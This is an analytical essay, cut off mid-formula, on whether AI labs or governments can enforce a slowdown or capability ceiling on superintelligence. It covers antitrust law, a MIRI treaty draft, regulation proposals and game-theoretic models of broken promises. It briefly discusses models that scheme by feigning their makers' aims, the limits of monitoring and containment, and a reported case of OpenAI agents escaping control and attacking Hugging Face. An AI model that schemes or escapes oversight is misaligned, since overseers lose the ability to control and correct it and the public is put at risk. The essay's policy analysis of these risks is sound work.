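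Subscribers have already sued. Four paying users filed the suit on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*). They allege that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They say that slower progress would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for.

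On these facts the claim looks hard to prove. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to show that companies made an agreement, and three executives praising an essay did not settle any terms. But public statements can still create legal trouble. In 2004, the chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, told analysts that the company would raise its prices, and would return to a price war if its only rival kept pursuing its customers. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A promise to hold back only while rivals do has much the same structure, and a company that makes the promise explicit enough for rivals to rely on also creates evidence of an agreement.

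The suit is aimed at joint limits that companies set among themselves. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could "kill us all", but he doesn't trust private agreements among powerful companies to prevent it.

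In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. He is surely right about much of that work, because companies can share alignment research or warn each other about a dangerous flaw without limiting anyone's products. Agreeing on a shared limit to AI capabilities is much riskier legally, and OpenAI seems to know this, since Free Press Journal reports that the company asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal.

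Regulators could respond with guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful. But subscribers could still sue, and private plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Congress could pass a law to remove that risk. A similar law, the Defense Production Act, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises.

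## The view that only governments can make a limit hold

If Congress shielded AI companies from antitrust suits, they could agree on a limit, but any of them could still refuse to join, or join and later leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades, thinks governments should impose the limit whether or not the companies agree to it. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

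### Why MIRI would not bargain with the companies

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on companies. If OpenAI shut down, they say, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or somebody else would build superintelligence instead. They also doubt that Altman could shut OpenAI down, because the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him with someone who would "keep the money flowing". A chief executive's promise to stop is therefore not very credible if he could lose his job for keeping it.

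They also concluded in 2025, from public reports and private dealings, that the heads of the top AI companies aren't honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. They make a partial, low-confidence exception for Hassabis, who they say has consistently kept his word. Outsiders can't check those private dealings, so this conclusion is weak evidence for anyone else. But the argument about replacement would apply even to a company whose executives were trustworthy.

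That argument is a little overstated, because replacing a leading company takes time. MIRI's own researchers estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. A six-month delay has some value, but not much if making superintelligence safe takes decades, as MIRI thinks it may.

MIRI concludes that any plan that fails if Altman or the head of Google says no "is no plan at all". It advises governments to consult independent scientists and experts on chips and data centres, and to give the companies no vote.

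### What MIRI's agreement would ban

Four MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The researchers want nearly every other country to join, because without global enforcement the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would offer reluctant countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, or pressure them with sanctions.

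The draft limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that a developer may use to train a model.

| Total computation in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The draft's upper limit on training is about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they want to stop well before that point. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

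People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing specialised AI such as self-driving cars. But anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The draft also bans research into more capable general AI, probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (10²⁴ divided by 3⁵), and anybody could train it without permission. Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.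 Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but don't want to count on that being enough.

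MIRI admits that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but argues that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse. This comparison is fair if those people could control it, but MIRI's main argument is that nobody is close to being able to.

Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. A year later, by their estimate of progress, a developer can do about three times as much with the same computation, so governments would need lower limits to get the same protection.

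### A pause that starts in America

The AI Futures Project also wants an international deal, but it would start with a pause in the US. Lifland argues that the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. A pause could show this better than a speech because it would cost American companies a lot.

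The US would then try hard to negotiate either the project's own "Plan A" or MIRI's agreement. Lifland would let development resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. The prospect of Americans resuming gives China a reason to sign, but it also gives Chinese developers a reason to catch up during the talks. The pause would therefore work best if the negotiations were quick.

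How much governments need to do depends on how long the slowdown must last. MIRI wants the option of a slowdown lasting decades, Lifland wants many years, and Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Even Amodei's figure is longer than a six-month lead, so a purely American slowdown would be too short for any of them unless it also slowed Chinese developers or the US found another way to hold them back.

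If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow somewhat too. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies use American models for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. An American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing.

They think the US government could impose a pause almost immediately by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A looser rule might require 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish, leaving 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. In the long run they would prefer a legal limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% existential risk per month. That would allow up to about 11% over a year, more than the 10% chance of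 extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, so it is hard to imagine a government adopting that number.

### A company that asks for regulation

Amodei rejects a pause, but he does want the law to restrain his company. His November essay outlines legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
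2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test and audit frontier models. The government could block a release, or training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. Parekh, who worked at Goldman Sachs for two decades, compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside banks.
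4. A waiting period would act as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. An agency could lengthen it substantially beyond the initial 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency would pace the frontier by stopping models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, and calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay. It is also the main difference from OpenAI's proposal of the same day, which gives governments no role. In effect, Amodei is asking for a conditional capability ceiling that Anthropic could not waive for itself. The ceiling would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so it would not have to trust their promises.

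Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked that the government be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei's version explicitly covers training too.

It is reasonable to suspect the motives of a market leader that asks for regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf thinks we should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

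However, capability thresholds would usually stop the leading company first, so it would be strange for a leader to want them unless it also expected to have the best safety evidence. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted weak federal rules would normally ask for limits on state laws and protection from lawsuits.

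Still, a developer gives up much less by asking for a law than by obeying one. Amodei calls his text an early outline, and Congress has not passed anything like it. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Parekh notes that a federal bill would need President Trump's signature.

Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts it more than the companies to weigh the risks. But he expects endless disputes over whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing risk is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei considered such a cap in September but now prefers thresholds because, as Parekh explains, they reward companies for making models safer.

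### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen a much weaker approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the accord makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in outside auditors, and give their boards a role in oversight.

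The companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each must form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

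None of these commitments limits capability. A company could meet every deadline and still start training a superintelligence on 1 February. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. On the Accord's present terms, that would only make the controls and audits compulsory. Auditors could still be useful to a later agreement, because they would already be inside the companies when a capability limit needed checking.

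### Whether governments would keep their word

Governments race too, and they break treaties. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it military dominance would be similarly tempted to cheat.

MIRI replies in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because they would die along with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares cite North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies. They accept that some leader may not see the danger, and argue that an alliance of major powers would then have to deter that leader, with military force if necessary. They give the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025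 as a precedent.

This reply requires leaders to be very frightened. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. Perhaps it should, but a 10% estimate is much closer to the reckless government's 5% than to certainty.

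The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the world has avoided nuclear war for eighty years, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and four of them got theirs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. The world has survived those failures, but if MIRI is right that one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, it would not survive a single failure of a ban on superintelligence.

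Unlike companies, governments can inspect buildings, seize chips and punish people who break the law, so a limit could hold even if some developers wanted to break it. But it is hard to get governments to want a limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, and there has been a little progress on this. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

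## The view that a careful company should not promise to stop

Until governments impose a limit, a careful company has to decide for itself whether to promise to stop. Some people who take the danger of superintelligence seriously think it shouldn't. Their most common reason is that a less careful company would take its place. They also argue that people would die waiting for better medicine, and that no one today knows much about where a company should stop.

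### Why a careful company might carry on

Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In early 2025, he made a version of the replacement argument. He started with the high-assurance safety case, a documented argument that a system is very unlikely to cause disaster, and set the standard at a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He gave frontier companies less than a 20% chance of meeting that standard if, within four years, they build and use AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

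One obstacle is theft, because a company would have to protect its model from the most determined efforts of the world's best intelligence services. Another is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its makers' aims while pursuing others. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence on scheming would look very favourable. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at about 3%, and the company would need further evidence strong enough to cut the odds thirteenfold. He saw a 40% chance that monitoring and containment could not achieve even a tenfold cut at a bearable cost.

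A company that promised to wait for such a safety case would therefore probably have to wait many years. Greenblatt didn't expect any company to do this alone, and he thought that a company notably more responsible than its rivals probably shouldn't, because if it keeps going, it can use its powerful but unproven models to reduce the risk from everyone else's. He wrote that he would think worse of Anthropic if he believed it would pause on those terms.

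He also guessed that a company that thought it was imposing a 5% existential risk every year would probably carry on. He thought at least some companies would pause and concentrate on warning the public if their leaders put the risk above 50%. Part of his evidence was that few companies had officially said that slowing down might ever be good. That is now out of date, since Amodei and Altman have both said so. But neither has promised a long halt while rivals continue, so his prediction has held up so far.

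Nearly every company can use this argument to justify continuing. Greenblatt himself expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason in the same way. If every frontier developer believes it is the careful one, they will all continue, and most of them will be wrong. The argument also assumes that the careful company's unproven models will reduce the danger more than they add to it, but one of those models could be the one that escapes.

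Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes between burning a lead and dropping out of the race. A company burns a lead when it slows down while it is ahead and spends the extra time on safety. If it drops out, it lets the others pass. The replacement argument has little force against burning a lead, because the company is still in front when it resumes.

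Carlsmith accepts that if a company drops out, the others will go on creating the danger, but he sees several possible reasons to drop out anyway. Leaving might slightly reduce the pressure on everyone else, and the company could put more of its resources into safety research that others can use. Its leaders might also refuse to be the people who destroy humanity, even if somebody else is going to. That last reason is a moral one, so unlike the case for using up a lead over rivals, it doesn't depend on how quickly a rival catches up.

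### How far behind the next developer is

Most published estimates compare closed models, which companies run on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

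Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general capability. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. The gap also depends on the test. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public data, but 8 to 10 months on those with private data. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

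All these figures overstate what one company would achieve by stopping alone, because its nearest competitor also builds closed models. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind on 166 points (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is eight points above Gemini 4 Argon, the same as the average gap between closed and open-weight models this year, which Epoch AI equates to about four months. Even Google's October model was therefore only months behind Anthropic's record, and a company that stopped alone would probably lose its lead within months, if not weeks.

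If all the leading closed developers stopped together, the relevant gap would be the one between their models and open-weight models. That gap probably understates the time they would gain, because open-weight developers would no longer have anyone to follow. It measures only how long ago the leading models were as capable as open-weight models are now. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed. Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up", and nobody has seen how fast their developers would progress if they were in the lead.

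Chinese developers would also have fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Carlsmith calculates how long such a gap could take to overcome, using an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months. A developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings to catch up, which would take a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Kimi's developers are evidently catching up much faster than this, so the strongest Chinese companies would probably need less than two years. Automated AI research could shorten the time further.

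A recent case shows how long it can take others to match a capability that one company holds back. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found similarly strong abilities in Zhipu's model, which the company had released without meaningful safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but their finding is what one would expect if the replacement argument is correct.

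Restricting access to Mythos was still useful. The organisations with early access used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. A delay of a few months can be very valuable if people use it well. But Anthropic kept developing its models while it restricted access, so it gave up far less than a company that stopped would.

### What a delay would cost

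About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this to argue that long delays often leave people alive today worse off. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation when doing nothing is also dangerous.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of the bad outcome is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%.

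The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas a company that holds back for safety usually means to continue later. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. He doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable or that his paper supports any particular policy.

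His next model is more useful here because it allows for waiting. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate *m*₀, which would drop to *m*₁ after a successful launch. The delay that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Roughly, it pays to wait for as long as another year of research prevents more deaths than the year itself costs. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years.

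Greater wealth and comfort after the launch would also favour launching sooner. But once people stand to gain centuries of good life, surviving to enjoy them matters most, and making those centuries a thousand times better changes the best launch date very little.

Carlsmith objects to Bostrom's death rate, *m*₀, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year to match the 40 remaining years of life he assumes. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. The choice of rate greatly affects the result. The table applies both rates to Bostrom's formula, assuming that research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year.

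| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | about 8 months | about 11 years |
| 50% | about 9 years | about 20 years |

The longest delays in the right-hand column are somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. But if changing a single disputed input can lengthen the delay from eight months to a decade, a company can't use the formula to decide how long to wait.

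Carlsmith also counts future generations. For them, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy civilisation first, which he puts at roughly 0.1% a year. Whether or not future generations are counted, a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks is quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years. He agrees with Bostrom that waiting has drawbacks, and he criticises people who would hold out for something like a formal proof of safety.

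The cost-of-delay argument is also hard to combine with the replacement argument. If a rival would build superintelligence three months later anyway, a company that stops delays the benefits by three months at most. Stopping could delay them by decades, and deprive a generation of cures, only if no rival were close behind.

### The option to stop

A company that is willing to stop may still not want to name a capability ceiling in advance. It would have to choose the ceiling before it knew which capabilities were dangerous or which safeguards worked, and could easily set it too high or too low. Greenblatt pointed out that any strong, simple commitment is likely to force a bad decision in some circumstances. He accepted that some promises might be worth making anyway, but not a promise to wait for a high-assurance safety case.

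Bostrom adds that the best time to pause is probably late. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a developer has the capability for a dangerous system, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of slower but still rapid work. A ceiling that stopped the company from building the system would prevent this faster progress. Bostrom would rather reach that capability quickly and then pause before full deployment. The idea that safety work goes best just before the dangerous step is old and appears among the objections listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

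Bostrom's plan depends on the developer keeping control of the system while studying it, which OpenAI failed to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A company that can't be sure of keeping control needs to stop earlier.

Carlsmith is also wary of fixing everything in advance, but he wants much more preparation for a halt. He calls this "building the brakes", by which he means creating the ability to slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing asked for much the same thing. Carlsmith would like standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet them and move on, rather than a single long pause.

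He replies to people who oppose restraint that if they admit humanity needs more time to survive in some realistic cases, their plan in those cases is to die. He also disagrees with people who think restraint is hopeless, because political will could change drastically as AI transforms the world, and even a few extra years would help, since the first extra years of safety research are probably the most valuable. He shares the fear that enforcing a worldwide limit could concentrate power dangerously, but he thinks this hardly applies to a company that drops out on its own, since the company doesn't need power over anyone else.

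If the company will decide well when the time comes, keeping the option to stop is better than promising to stop, but time inconsistency makes that doubtful. Bostrom recommends a policy that responds to safety tests, rather than a fixed launch date, but he recognises that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

A company could keep most of this flexibility by promising to stop if its models produced specified test results, rather than at a fixed level of capability. This wouldn't satisfy Greenblatt, because a careful company that stopped when its models failed the tests would still give its rivals the lead. For him, the promise would also have to depend on what those rivals were doing.

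## When competition makes it pay to break the promise

Suppose two companies each promise to stay below a capability ceiling as long as the other does. Whether they keep the promise depends partly on what each could gain by breaking it. A small game with invented numbers makes this easier to work out.

In each period, say three months, both companies choose at the same time whether to stay below the ceiling (hold) or go above it (cross). The table gives one company's payoff, a single score for everything it cares about in that period, from profit to reputation.

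| | Rival holds | Rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 3 | 0 |
| Company crosses | 5 | 1 |

If they play only once, both cross. If its rival holds, a company gets 5 by crossing and 3 by holding. If its rival crosses, the company gets 1 by crossing and 0 by holding. Crossing is better either way, so each company ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and promising beforehand doesn't help, because a promise doesn't change any of the payoffs.

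### Punishing a breach later

Real companies compete repeatedly, so each can threaten to race if the other crosses. Suppose a breach takes *k* periods to discover, and both companies cross in every period after that. The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. With three-month periods and *d* = 0.95, a company values profit a year away at about 81% of profit now (0.95⁴).

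A company that always holds gets 3 per period, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*) today. A company that crosses gets 5 in each of the first *k* periods and 1 in every later one, which is worth

[5(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ] / (1 − *d*).

Holding is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, or

*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator, 2, is the company's extra payoff per period while nobody notices the broken promise, and the denominator, 4, is how far its payoff falls once somebody does.

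If discovery takes one period, *d* needs to be only 0.5, so even a very impatient company keeps its promise. If discovery takes four periods, *d* must be about 0.84. Slow detection weakens the promise, but on these numbers only very slow detection would ruin it. A company with a *d* of 0.95 would keep its promise as long as its rival noticed a breach within 13 periods, or more than three years.

The value of crossing alone is likely to grow. If it is *T* instead of 5, the condition for holding becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1). With *d* = 0.95 and *k* = 4, the company does better by crossing once *T* reaches about 12, even though it is as patient as before and its rival would notice just as quickly. Outside inspection could reduce *k*, and a large enough penalty could bring *T* back down.

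### A lead that nobody can take back

The calculation above assumes that the punishment always works. Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the company that crosses gains a permanent lead before anyone discovers the breach, and goes on getting 5 per period whatever its rival does. Its expected payoff after discovery rises from 1 to 5*p* + (1 − *p*), and the condition for holding becomes

*d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5/(1 − *p*).

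With *d* = 0.95 and *k* = 4, the promise fails once *p* exceeds about 0.39. If *p* is above 0.5, the promise fails at any level of patience, because *d*ᵏ is never more than 1.

The threat of later punishment is less effective at deterring a company from secretly building superintelligence. When a member of a price-fixing cartel cheats, the others can soon cut their own prices, so the cheat gains only a few months of extra sales. A company that secretly built superintelligence might use it to improve its models faster than anyone could follow. Its rivals could still carry out their threat to race, but they would be too late to win. If both companies expect superintelligence to settle the contest, they know there will be no later round in which to punish cheating, so the threat is weakest just when cheating is most tempting.

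The danger of a permanent lead may also grow while everyone is keeping the promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of computing power keep growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed after two years, it would need less than six months, although the visible gap between the countries wouldn't have changed. The leader therefore has less time to discover a breach and respond the longer the pause lasts.

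Gan finds that agreements between equals are harder still, because a country that cheats is ahead at once. In Gan's example, cooperation between equals never starts if a six-month lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, cooperation can last about a year. Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so these results are not forecasts. But the leading American companies are much closer to equals than to a leader and a distant follower, so the harder case probably applies to them.

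### When crossing could destroy the company

The game has so far left out the reason for having a ceiling. Let crossing carry a risk *r* of a disaster, in which the company gets −10 instead of its normal payoff, and go back to a single round. Against a rival that holds, a company that crosses expects

5(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 5 − 15*r*.

Once *r* exceeds 2/15, or about 13%, this is less than the 3 the company gets by holding. Above that level, a company that trusts its rival to hold has no reason to cross, even if nobody would find out.

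If its rival crosses, a company's best choice depends on who would suffer the disaster. Suppose the disaster would hit both companies, and a second company crossing wouldn't make it more likely. A company that holds then expects −10*r*, and one that crosses expects (1 − *r*) − 10*r*. Crossing is better for any *r* below 1, because it adds an expected gain of 1 − *r* without increasing the danger.

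So above 2/15, each company wants to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, which the signatories of the July letter seemed to have in mind. "Both hold" and "both cross" are both equilibria, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. A promise can now help even if there is no punishment for breaking it, because it gives the rival a reason to expect that the company will hold. The table shows how confident a company must be that its rival will hold before holding is the better choice.

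| Risk of disaster (*r*) | Payoff from crossing alone (holding together gives 3) | Chance that the rival holds needed for holding to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.25 | Crossing always pays more |
| 15% | 2.75 | 77% |
| 20% | 2 | 44% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 22% |

Which game the companies are playing therefore depends on their beliefs about risk, which may differ. Suppose one company puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will cross whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will cross too, although it would have held back if its rival were equally worried. Evidence that persuaded the first company of the danger would help more here than another promise from the second.

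*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the same argument with fewer numbers. In its model, nobody gains or loses if nobody builds superintelligence, winning is worth *W*, and doom is a loss of *D*. The race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The essay points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be possible.

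That conclusion depends heavily on how much developers want to win. A commenter on the essay objected that superintelligence could let an individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. An executive who believed this might consider winning almost as good as doom is bad, and would then accept a risk of doom close to 50%. A company also counts only its own losses, so it will tolerate more risk than the public would.

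Some evidence suggests that the chief executives see the race as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei said he would prefer it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. However, neither man committed himself to anything by answering, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

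### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that because a catastrophe harms everyone no matter who causes it, the risk cancels out of each player's decision, and each player acts on the fear of coming second. The risk also cancels in the game above when the rival crosses, since −10*r* appears in the payoffs for both choices. But it doesn't cancel when the rival holds, because the company can avoid the disaster by holding too. So the argument works only for a company that already expects somebody else to cross.

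Even then, the risk cancels out only if the second racer adds nothing to it. Earlier models assumed the opposite. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats AI development as a series of rounds. A developer that skips safety work moves faster but risks a setback that its careful rival doesn't share. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others expose the unsafe developer, whose products then earn nothing.

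If the disaster in the two-company game is personal in this way, a company whose rival crosses gets 0 by holding and 1 − 11*r* by crossing, so it should hold once *r* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold is the same if the disaster hits everyone but each company that crosses adds an independent risk of *r*. In either case, if *r* exceeds 2/15, a company should hold whatever its rival does, without needing anybody's promise.

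Between 9% and 13%, a company still gains by crossing if its rival holds back, but if the rival crosses first, the company would rather stay out than add to the danger. Its threat to race in response is therefore not credible, and the rival may know it. Whichever company crosses first can do so without the other following.

If two companies training dangerous systems are nearly twice as likely as one company to lose control of a system, a company can reduce the danger by staying out even when its rival doesn't. That would weaken the argument that a careful company should carry on because a rival would build the same system anyway, since the argument assumes that one more developer near the frontier adds little risk.

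### What published models of AI races find

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

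If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

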